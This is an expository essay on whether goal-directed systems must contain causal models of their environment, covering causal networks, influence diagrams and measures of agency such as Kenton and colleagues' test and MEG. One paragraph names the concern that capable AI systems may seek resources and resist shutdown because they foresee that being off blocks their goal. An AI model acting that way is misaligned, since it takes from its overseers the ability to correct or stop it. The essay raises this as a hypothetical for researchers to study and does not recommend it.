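# Can a system be goal-directed without a causal model of its environment?

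## The question and the concepts it needs

A system is goal-directed when it acts in a way that brings about a particular outcome and that outcome explains why it acts that way. For example, a mouse that finds the cheese wherever it lies is goal-directed, and so is a program that steers a robot to whichever room its owner names. A causal model describes which variables influence which, well enough to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. Engineers sometimes build such a model into a machine as a separate part, but often they do not and the machine still reaches its goals. The question is whether such a machine must contain a causal model even though nobody built one into it.

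Researchers disagree on this question. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) traces the view that no model is needed to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perceiving and acting alone. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the opposing view that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning.

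### A barometer and an umbrella

Suppose that when the air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls and a storm follows some hours later. A householder who has noticed that storms follow a low needle takes an umbrella on mornings when the needle is low. Pushing the needle down with a finger does not bring a storm. Richard Jeffrey used a version of this case in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives it as the standard example of a spurious correlation. The drop in pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm, but neither of those causes the other. Someone who already knows the pressure can't improve the forecast by reading the needle. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this by saying that the pressure "screens off" the needle from the storm.

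The correlation is all the householder needs, as long as nobody tampers with the barometer. Papineau (1978) includes this condition in his statement of the problem, where the barometer falls and nobody has "fiddled with" it. If a child jams the needle at "fair" and it rains, a householder who simply relies on the needle will go out without an umbrella. One who understands why the needle used to work, and who hears about the child, will stop consulting it. In this example, the question is whether someone who chooses well about the umbrella, through every kind of tampering they hear about, must know that the pressure moves the needle.

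Observing the barometer needle means reading it wherever the pressure has put it. Intervening on it means setting it from outside, overriding whatever normally moves it and leaving everything else alone. Pearl's notation distinguishes the two. P(storm | needle = low) is the probability of a storm given that someone sees a low needle, and it is high. P(storm | do(needle = low)) is the probability of a storm given that someone has set the needle to low, and it equals the ordinary frequency of storms.

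An experimenter's free choice does not always count as a change "from outside". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who freely chooses where to set the barometer needle, but bases the choice on the air pressure. The needle and the storm then stay correlated, even though the needle does not cause the storm. Using a randomising device to set the needle avoids this problem. A clean intervention must also influence the effect only through the variable in question. A useless pill may speed recovery through the placebo effect, but that recovery is not evidence that the drug works.

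A causal Bayesian network turns all this into arithmetic. It consists of a graph, whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never in a circle, and a table for each variable giving its probabilities for every state of its direct causes. In the hallway one arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination:

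P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

To find out what happens when someone pushes the needle to "low", one deletes the needle's own table and keeps the rest:

P(pressure, storm | do(needle = low)) = P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

Summing over all values of the pressure leaves P(storm), as it should. Mathematicians call this rule the truncated factorisation. In the diagram, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the needle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls this "breaking the arrows".

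Observation alone does not settle which graph is right. A graph running from needle to pressure to storm can reproduce every frequency in the hallway equally well, so somebody who only read the dial and watched the sky could never rule it out. The graph fails when someone pushes the needle by hand, because it implies that the push lowers the pressure and makes a storm likely. A Bayesian network is causal if it gives the right answers for interventions as well as observations.

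Pearl sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from another, such as how likely a storm is when the barometer needle is low. Intervention concerns what an action would do, such as how likely a storm is if I push the needle down. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. If the needle fell yesterday and a storm came, would the storm still have come had someone held the needle up? To answer this, we use what happened to update our beliefs about the background conditions, including the pressure. We then remove the arrow into the needle from the causal diagram, set the needle high, and recompute. The storm still comes, with certainty. If we instead asked the interventional question about an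 unknown morning, the answer would be the ordinary frequency of storms.

A model that can answer questions on a higher level can also answer those below it, but a model limited to a lower level cannot always answer those above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example. Suppose that 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6% of people not exposed, and that the groups do not differ in any other way. Ted was exposed and developed lung cancer. The probability that he would have stayed healthy without the exposure could be anywhere between 0.45 and 1, because we cannot tell from these figures how many people asbestos protects from the disease. A table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning on the level of association, and bandit problems, in which a learner tries actions and observes the reward from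 each, on the level of intervention.

### The umbrella as a decision problem

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for decisions and for the utility those decisions are meant to raise. By convention, chance nodes are round, decision nodes are square and utility nodes are diamond-shaped. In the umbrella problem, the round nodes are pressure, needle and storm, with the same two arrows as before. The square node is the choice to take the umbrella or leave it. A dashed arrow runs into it from the needle because the householder sees the needle before choosing. The pressure and the storm have no arrow into the choice because the householder sees neither beforehand. The diamond is the householder's comfort that day. It has arrows from the storm and the umbrella because getting wet is unpleasant, and so is carrying an umbrella in sunshine. No arrow leads from the umbrella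 to the weather because the choice doesn't affect it.

Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a system trained towards an objective would have an incentive to do. In both uses, the diagram comes without a table for the decision node. The decision-maker must supply this table, which is the policy, the rule that maps what a system observes (and the goal it receives, if any) to what it does. An example is "Take the umbrella if the needle is low, otherwise leave it".

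Regret here is the difference in expected utility between a policy and the best possible policy for the same task that uses the same observations. Bad luck therefore does not count as regret. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home when the barometer reads high and is caught in a freak storm may have no regret in this sense.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it now faces. Richens and Everitt model such shifts as interventions on the chance nodes, such as jamming the needle. With the needle jammed, a householder who follows the old rule never takes the umbrella. If storms are frequent enough to make carrying one every day worthwhile, the rule now has positive regret, although it worked well before the needle jammed. If somebody instead bent the needle so that it read a fixed amount too low while still following the pressure, the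 householder would only need to move the threshold. Richens and Everitt note that some shifts do not fit this scheme, for instance when new variables enter the environment or when something selects which cases the system gets to see.

A machine could learn its umbrella policy by model-free or model-based learning. In model-free learning, it takes the umbrella on some mornings and leaves it on others, then repeats whatever turned out comfortable for each position of the needle. No separate component predicts consequences. In model-based learning, it learns to predict how each choice would turn out, then plans by comparing the predictions and picking the better option. Planning does not guarantee a correct causal model. A machine could plan carefully using the prediction that low needles precede storms and still do as badly as a model-free learner once the needle jams.

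### Predicting the next state and knowing the causes

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term "world model" applied to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and remarks that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. In the useful narrower sense, a world model is anything that predicts how the environment will change, given its present state and an action. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation of the transition function, P(next state | present state, action). A world model is implicit if no one built it as a separate part but it can be recovered from the system's behaviour or internal activity.

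Such a model can be very accurate and still not determine a causal graph. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within the same moment. Almost any transition function is compatible with X causing Y and also with Y causing X. In the hallway, a model might predict tomorrow's pressure, needle and weather perfectly from today's, for either choice about the umbrella, without specifying whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. It would have to specify the direction only if pushing the needle were among the actions it covered. The distinction matters because Richens and Everitt's theorems are about the graph, while those of Richens and colleagues are about the transition function, and a proof about the transition function does not automatically apply to the graph.

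A prediction that takes an action as input does not always describe what the action does. Rain is likelier on days when people carry umbrellas, so a model fitted to a log of those days will predict rain from umbrellas. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, state that one may read such a prediction as the effect of an intervention when the actions in the data were random or when no unmeasured factor influenced both the action and the outcome. The mistake can be large, as in another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On any day, a woman named Cheryl has a 0.2 probability of a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect and that makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she does not. If she treats her choice as an intervention,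 the chance is 0.26 either way, so skipping the banana would not lower her risk.

### Whose model is it?

An observer can easily mistake their own causal model of a goal-directed system for one that the system has. Suppose a mother pins a note by the hallway barometer telling her young son to take an umbrella when the needle is low, and he obeys it. A neighbour who watches him leave each morning may explain his behaviour with a complete diagram of pressure, needle, storm and comfort, but that model belongs to the neighbour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses an observer's model. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper draws a causal graph of a mouse and its cheese to measure how well the hypothesis of a goal predicts the mouse's moves, and the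 measure does not require the mouse to have such a graph. Observers can also ascribe too much to a system. Classical theorems of decision theory let an observer fit beliefs and preferences to behaviour, and Richens and colleagues point out that this may be possible even for a policy that acts at random.

The mother's knowledge is different because it explains why the note is a good one. She stands for the process that built the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the role of this process with a thermostat. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before and make things worse, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, if engineers train a policy by reward and then freeze it, the frozen policy does not adapt to a changed environment, though retraining there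 would produce a different policy. A designer presumably has a causal model, but it is much less clear whether a training process, which adapts by trial and error, contains anything that should be called one.

That leaves the boy himself, or the trained network, about which three increasingly strong claims are often confused. The first is that information about something, such as the air pressure, is present in the system, meaning that an outsider could recover it from what the system does or from what goes on inside. When Richens and Everitt call a policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, they mean that anything one can work out from the model can also be worked out from the policy. A long card listing the right choice for each kind of tampering might pass that test, though no part of it stands for the pressure. The second claim is that the system represents the pressure, meaning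 that a particular inner state stands for it, varies with it and can be wrong. The third is that the system uses that representation to choose actions, meaning that changing the inner state alone would change what the system does, just as a change in the weather would. The same three claims apply to the arrows between variables, which are what a causal model adds.

Authors define representation differently. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, says that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property only if the network uses the information to do its task. She also requires that misrepresentation be possible, a condition that *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, count anything an investigator can decode as represented, and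 treat use as a separate finding. Part of their evidence for this distinction comes from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will classify it.

Showing that a system uses an inner state does not establish how it uses that state. Hu and colleagues report that suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, while birds with permanent damage there soon recover, so the sudden effect does not by itself reveal what the region was doing. Similarly, an inner state that tracks pressure might lead a system to take an umbrella by reflex, or by planning, in which the system uses the state to compare what would happen with and without one.

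The difference affects how dangerous an AI system could be, and in what way. Kenton and colleagues give two reasons for concern about systems that competently pursue goals. The first is that their behaviour can go wrong in conditions the designers never anticipated. This can happen without any foresight, and lacking a causal model makes it worse, as it does for the householder with the jammed needle. The second is that such systems may seek resources or try to preserve themselves, because doing so helps with almost any goal. In the usual argument, a system resists being switched off because it foresees that being off would keep it from its goal. Many threat models, the step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm, depend on this kind of foresight. A pattern-matching system, which responds to new situations by their similarity to past examples, might also resist because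 it had learned from examples of resistance, and someone trying to prevent that would do better to start with those examples.

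## Definitions that judge goal-directedness from behaviour

Dennett contrasts two ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he calls stances. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the thing's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, assigns it beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever is sensible given them.

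*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three examples to show where each stance works. For a falling stone, the physical stance is better, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a program that plays the board game Go, the intentional stance is clearly better. DeepMind's AlphaGo contains a network that picks moves from the current position and plays well even without the full program's search through future moves. A mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

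Anyone who predicts the network's moves in this way must know which moves tend to win. The intentional stance therefore requires the observer to have a model of the effects of actions, but it sets no condition on what happens inside the network.

Decision theorists reached a similar position by starting from preferences. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about choices between lotteries with known probabilities. If someone can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions called continuity and independence, they choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem derives utilities but not beliefs, because the lotteries' probabilities are already given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem uses preferences between acts to derive both utilities and probabilities for the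 states the world might be in. An act assigns a consequence to each of those states.

Suppose the householder values a day without the umbrella at 1 if it stays dry and 0 if there is a storm, and a day with the umbrella at 0.8 either way. Taking the umbrella is better whenever the probability of a storm exceeds 0.2. An observer who knows these values and sees the householder take it can conclude that the householder acts as if a storm had a probability of at least 0.2. Without knowing the values, the observer can't conclude this, because someone who thinks storms are rare but hardly minds carrying an umbrella would also take it. Levine notes that the same behaviour is generally consistent with many combinations of model and goal. Savage gets a unique answer only by assuming that people can rank every conceivable act, including ones nobody will ever offer them, and that a consequence is worth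 the same in every state.

Neither theorem implies that anything in the householder's head corresponds to the probability. The probability is also not a causal belief, because it concerns which state the world is in. The observer who sets up the problem describes each act by what it would bring about in each state, so the causal knowledge is again the observer's.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and compares two explanations. On the "device" explanation, the system follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. On the "agent" explanation, it chooses outputs that serve some goal. If the observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

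P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each term on the right is an average over many specific hypotheses, such as all the rules a device might follow or all the goals an agent might have.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a simulated maze that contained four coloured balloons. In this set-up, a device responds only to its own last move and to what lies directly in front of it, either a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ different devices. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal. For each balloon, the observer's program computes the best routes through the maze and assumes that the agent usually takes a best step but errs at some unknown rate.

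The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigned to a movement. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Movement of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
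| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Orseau and colleagues calculated odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle was an agent when it went straight to a balloon. It also counted as an agent when it took the slow route, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would rarely have got there. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. They found the agent explanation more likely in that case only after allowing for occasional changes of goal.

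The causal model in this experiment was in the observer's program, which specified where every move led. The triangle itself had no inner workings, since the experimenters chose its moves.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how the observer measures complexity. One natural method gives more weight to hypotheses that can be expressed as shorter computer programs. But a device's program can include a general-purpose planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising computing time as well, which counts against devices that plan. If the time agents use for planning is then ignored, almost anything may look like an agent, and the observer has to add a penalty for agents too. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer's choices and call their definition "relative" in the paper's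 subtitle.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, if a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is so short that positing a goal could not shorten it. Second, because the method considers only what a system actually does, it can wrongly classify a system as an agent when its behaviour is optimal only by accident. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to do anything.

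### Would it act differently if its actions worked differently?

Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider, so it does not count as an agent.

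Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting it are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

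A mouse that wants the cheese goes right. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse can find out. The two figures swap, and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. If both change, it should go right again. Kenton and colleagues count the mouse as an agent if its choice follows these changes, but not if it goes right regardless.

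To show this in a diagram, they give each variable a second node, called a mechanism node, for the rule that produces the variable. The mouse's final position has a mechanism node for how slippery the ice is, the reward has one for where the cheese tends to be, and the mouse's choice has one for its policy. An arrow from the ice's mechanism node to the policy's means that changing the ice would change the policy. The mechanism nodes also separate two kinds of intervention. Picking up the mouse once and putting it on the left changes its position but gives it nothing to adapt to. If someone changes the ice for every future run, the mouse can learn about the change and choose differently.

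The mechanism nodes also help distinguish what a system wants from what it merely uses. Suppose the experimenters start giving out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments, each changing one mechanism while holding the others fixed, to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally to every change.

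Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a system that recommends online content. Everitt and colleagues had suggested that such a system would have no incentive to shift people's opinions if engineers trained it to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model of the user comes from. If engineers fitted it to records of past clicks, then the way people's opinions respond to content affected the model and, through it, the recommender's policy. The policy would be different if people had responded differently. In that case, the recommender influences opinions in a goal-directed way, even if nobody gave it an account of how opinions change.

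Under this definition, the algorithm produces the causal graph, so the experimenter does not need to know it in advance. The experimenter does need to choose the variables and be able to change each mechanism separately. The system must adapt, but the definition does not specify how. Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about a change through repeated trials. A mouse that only repeats whatever recently brought it cheese would switch sides after enough failures, and so would satisfy the definition without ever predicting the result of a move.

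A thermostat fails the test when an air conditioner replaces its heater, and a frozen policy fails it when the environment changes, because neither adapts. Both pass if we count the designers or the training process as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. On this view, if a causal model explains why a thermostat works, we should expect the engineer to have that model.

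### Systems that read about the change

The verdict on frozen policies is harder to apply to a language model. Its weights are fixed after training, but it can read in its prompt how the world has changed. For example, if a language model is steering a robot mouse across the ice and is told in its prompt that the cheese is now usually on the left, it sends the mouse left.

Whether a frozen language model has adapted its policy depends on what we call the policy. If the policy is the entire mapping from prompts to moves, it has stayed the same, and the prompt is another observation. If the policy is the rule the model follows after reading the prompt, it has changed because the prompt described a change in what the model's actions do. The second description seems fairer. Kenton and colleagues confidently classify humans as agents, and remark that it is easy to tell a human in ordinary language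 that the consequences of an action have changed. We could also describe a person as a fixed mapping from everything they have ever perceived to what they do next, and we would still say that people adapt. By the same reasoning, a frozen language model passes the test for any change that a prompt can describe and that the model responds to correctly. A thermostat fails because it has no input through which anyone could tell it about the air conditioner.

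However, the model responds to the description of a change, not to the change itself. If someone moves the cheese without updating the prompt, the model carries on as the thermostat does, unless its context also includes the results of its earlier moves. A correct response to one described change is also weak evidence of a causal model. A system that had only learned to go to the cheese's location given in the prompt would respond correctly to the moved cheese, but it would fail when the prompt described the more slippery ice, because the right move is then away from the cheese.

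In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) add an explicit condition about a system's internals to Kenton and colleagues' definition. A system has what they call functional agency if it can act towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They grade the representation by Pearl's three levels. In their comparison, a thermostat has no such representation because the model is implicit in its design, a language model has only associations between prompts and responses, and a human can reason about counterfactuals. Since association is enough for a low grade, even this stricter definition does not quite require a causal model. Miehling and colleagues assign the grades by argument, without testing any system, so experiments could overturn the low grade for language models.

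### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The definition of Kenton and colleagues sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that comes in degrees, and they built it on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing to the extent that it helps us predict. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with n options, its formula is

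MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[log π′(action | observation) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the policy under study, E_π is the average over what that policy actually does, and π′ is a prediction of its behaviour based on the supposed goal. The second logarithm is the score of a prediction that gives every option the same probability. MEG is the amount by which the best goal-based prediction outscores this uniform one. For a series of decisions, MEG adds up this difference across the decisions.

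The predictions π′ must allow for mistakes, or a clumsy mouse would count as having no goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success. "Entropy" in the name refers to this randomness, which they maximise to avoid assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, each of these policies chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures competence. β is zero for a system that acts at random and grows without limit as the system approaches perfection.

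In their example, the mouse can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right, each being equally likely, and heads towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives the step towards the cheese a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, exactly the mouse's own rate. Its average logarithm is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

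Blind guessing between two options scores log ½ = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so the mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well in reverse.

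We can replace the mouse with a card that has two rows. The first row is "cheese on the left: go left with probability 0.8, right with probability 0.2", and the second swaps the probabilities for cheese on the right. A motor with a random number generator carries out the instructions. The formula uses only the probabilities of the system's actions given its observations, and these are the same as the mouse's, so the card also scores 0.19. A card that always directs the motor towards the cheese scores 0.69. The score does not depend on anything the mouse may know about cheese, ice or its own legs, so a high MEG score cannot show that a system has a causal model.

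The observer needs more than a record of past behaviour, because the MEG score depends on what the system's actions bring about. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG on a causal graph, but in practice the observer only needs to be able to run different policies in the environment and record what happens. For example, the householder regularly takes an umbrella out before storms, so someone who looked only at correlations might suspect a plan to cause them. But storms are equally frequent under every policy for the umbrella, so the goal of causing storms favours no policy over any other and predicts the householder's behaviour no better than chance. The score for that goal is therefore zero, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any goal the system cannot influence.

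They also computed MEG for policies in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. Optimal policies scored 37.8 when the goal was to reach one specific square, and between 16.8 and 21.4 when the goal was to reach any of several squares. The scores were lower for the easier goal because more policies do well at an easy task, so success at it is weaker evidence of a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured. Suppose one householder relies on the barometer needle by rote and another understands why it works. As long as the needle works, the two behave alike and get the same score. Kenton and colleagues' test would distinguish them if a child jammed the needle and both householders heard about it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might combine the advantages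 of the two approaches, but they leave this for later work. They also criticise Kenton and colleagues for never defining what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism nodes, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing that has them.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise MEG, and some of their objections concern extreme cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of moving is equally good at finding it, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it moves, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it wants to end up there.

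The formula handles both cases. When every action leads to the same expected utility, β makes no difference, the only available prediction is a blind guess, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. They are right, but zero is the correct score if MEG measures evidence, because a mouse may want the black hole without its movements being able to show it. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent.

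Definitions without a numerical score need a separate rule for such cases. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define an agent in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* as something that responds rationally to its circumstances for some utility function. They point out that this makes everything an agent, because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. They therefore also require an agent's behaviour to differ between at least two circumstances. This excludes the stone, but a mouse that changed direction between situations for no reason would still qualify.

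Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece. It may want to eat it now, to keep it for later, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to the description always gives another possible goal, and no finite record of behaviour excludes them all. Experiments can exclude some, for example by replacing cheddar with mozzarella or feeding the mouse beforehand. Psychologists use similar tests to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of a particular food. MEG can also support a narrower goal over a broader one. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in the cliff experiment and then searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, they found one that rewarded only the nearest goal squares. These methods do not describe the goal completely, but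 an observer who needs to predict a system in a known range of situations only has to distinguish goals that would lead to different behaviour there.

The objection about interacting agents uses the example of two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may also be reasoning about the first. Rajcic and Søgaard draw each mouse's decision as a cause of the other's, so the arrows form a cycle, which a causal Bayesian network does not allow. Game theory offers ways around this, but the calculations grow exponentially, and the analyst has to assume a lot about what each mouse knows.

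If the mice move at the same moment, however, neither move can cause the other. Instead, their policies depend on each other. The diagrams of Kenton and colleagues can represent this because they allow cycles among mechanism nodes, though not among ordinary ones. Jørgensen and colleagues extend these diagrams to ask when several agents amount to one. Their example is a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions that another, the critic, rates highly, while the critic learns to predict the actual reward. The two components together pursue the reward, although neither does so alone. Jørgensen and colleagues explain this by showing that a simpler diagram with one reward-seeking agent faithfully summarises the detailed one.

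These replies show that one can describe interacting agents without contradiction, but the calculations still take a lot of computing, and errors remain. Kenton and colleagues report that their algorithm mistakes a human and a robot with a shared goal for a single agent. An observer can still compute MEG for one mouse by treating the other as part of the first mouse's environment, but the result holds only until the other mouse changes its behaviour.

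Rajcic and Søgaard are right that all these measures depend on the observer's choice of variables. In the extreme case, any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model by the text it produces would therefore reveal little. The measures can still be fairly objective, because two observers who agree on the variables, the supposed goal and the environment will compute the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if people state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. But their argument does undermine the inference from a high score to the claim that the system contains a goal or a model.

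### Reading internal states as beliefs

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle whether it is goal-directed, because systems with the same goal can implement it in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is evidence against looking for a common signature of a goal in the raw weights, but it has little bearing on methods that track how a system's internal states change as it works.

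Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a method of this second sort. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker receives only clues about the state of the world, and actions bring rewards and may change that state. They consider a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs, and ask whether someone can interpret each internal state as a belief about the hidden state of some POMDP, meaning a probability for each possibility. When an input changes the machine's internal state, the new state must represent exactly the belief that Bayes' rule derives from the old belief and the input. The outputs must also be the best actions given those beliefs. If both conditions hold, they call the machine together with the POMDP an agent.

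Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right side of a box and stays where it is. A machine smells it repeatedly, getting the correct side with probability 0.8 each time, and bets on a side after each smell. Its only internal state is a counter, which goes up by one for every smell from the left and down by one for every smell from the right. We can read a count of n as the belief that the odds of the cheese being on the left are 4ⁿ to 1, so counts of 0, 1 and 2 mean probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and about 0.94. These beliefs follow Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by four for each smell from the left and divides them by four for each smell from the right. The machine meets both conditions if it bets on the left whenever the count is positive and on the right whenever it is negative.

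A machine that remembers only the last smell does not meet the conditions for this problem. If "left" stands for a belief of 0.8, a second smell from the left should raise the belief to 0.94, but the machine's state stays the same. The machine meets them for a different problem, in which someone moves the cheese at random before every smell, because then 0.8 is correct each time. Biehl and Virgo allow this reading even if the cheese never moves, because they require only that a machine's beliefs be consistent with one another, and the model behind them may be wrong about the world.

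This is an advantage when a system pursues its goal based on a mistake. A mouse that walks confidently to where the cheese used to be looks aimless if we compare its path with the cheese's real position. For the same reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares what language models do with what they appear to believe about their surroundings.

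Unlike the behavioural definitions, Biehl and Virgo's requires a model on the system's side, because every reading includes a rule for how the hidden state responds to the machine's actions. But the hidden states, the rule and the rewards need to exist only in the mathematics of the reading. Even a machine with no outputs can have a reading in which it acts on the world. The definition also allows lookup tables. A machine could store its complete history of smells and find its bet in a table with one row for every possible history. Each history can stand for the belief that Bayes' rule would derive from it, so this machine meets the definition, as the counter does. The method is hard to apply to real systems because it requires full knowledge of the machine's internal workings and excludes anything that updates its beliefs only approximately.

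Some researchers define agency as requiring a world model. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, consider autonomy and goal-directedness too weak as criteria for agency. They require actions to rest on the system's own beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from its model of the world, and to be traceable to these internal states. Their framework comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism acts to bring about the observations it prefers. On this definition, the model need not be correct, but a system without one is not an agent, even if it reliably reaches a target.

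## Proofs about a system with a single goal

Some definitions require an agent to have a model. Whether a system needs a model to succeed is a separate question, which several mathematicians have tried to answer with proofs. The simplest case is a system that does one thing well in an environment whose rules never change.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved the statement in their paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded that anyone who designs a complex regulator has to build a model, and that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive.

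Their example of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The state of the bird and the gun, S, and the response of the hunter's brain, R, together determine the outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

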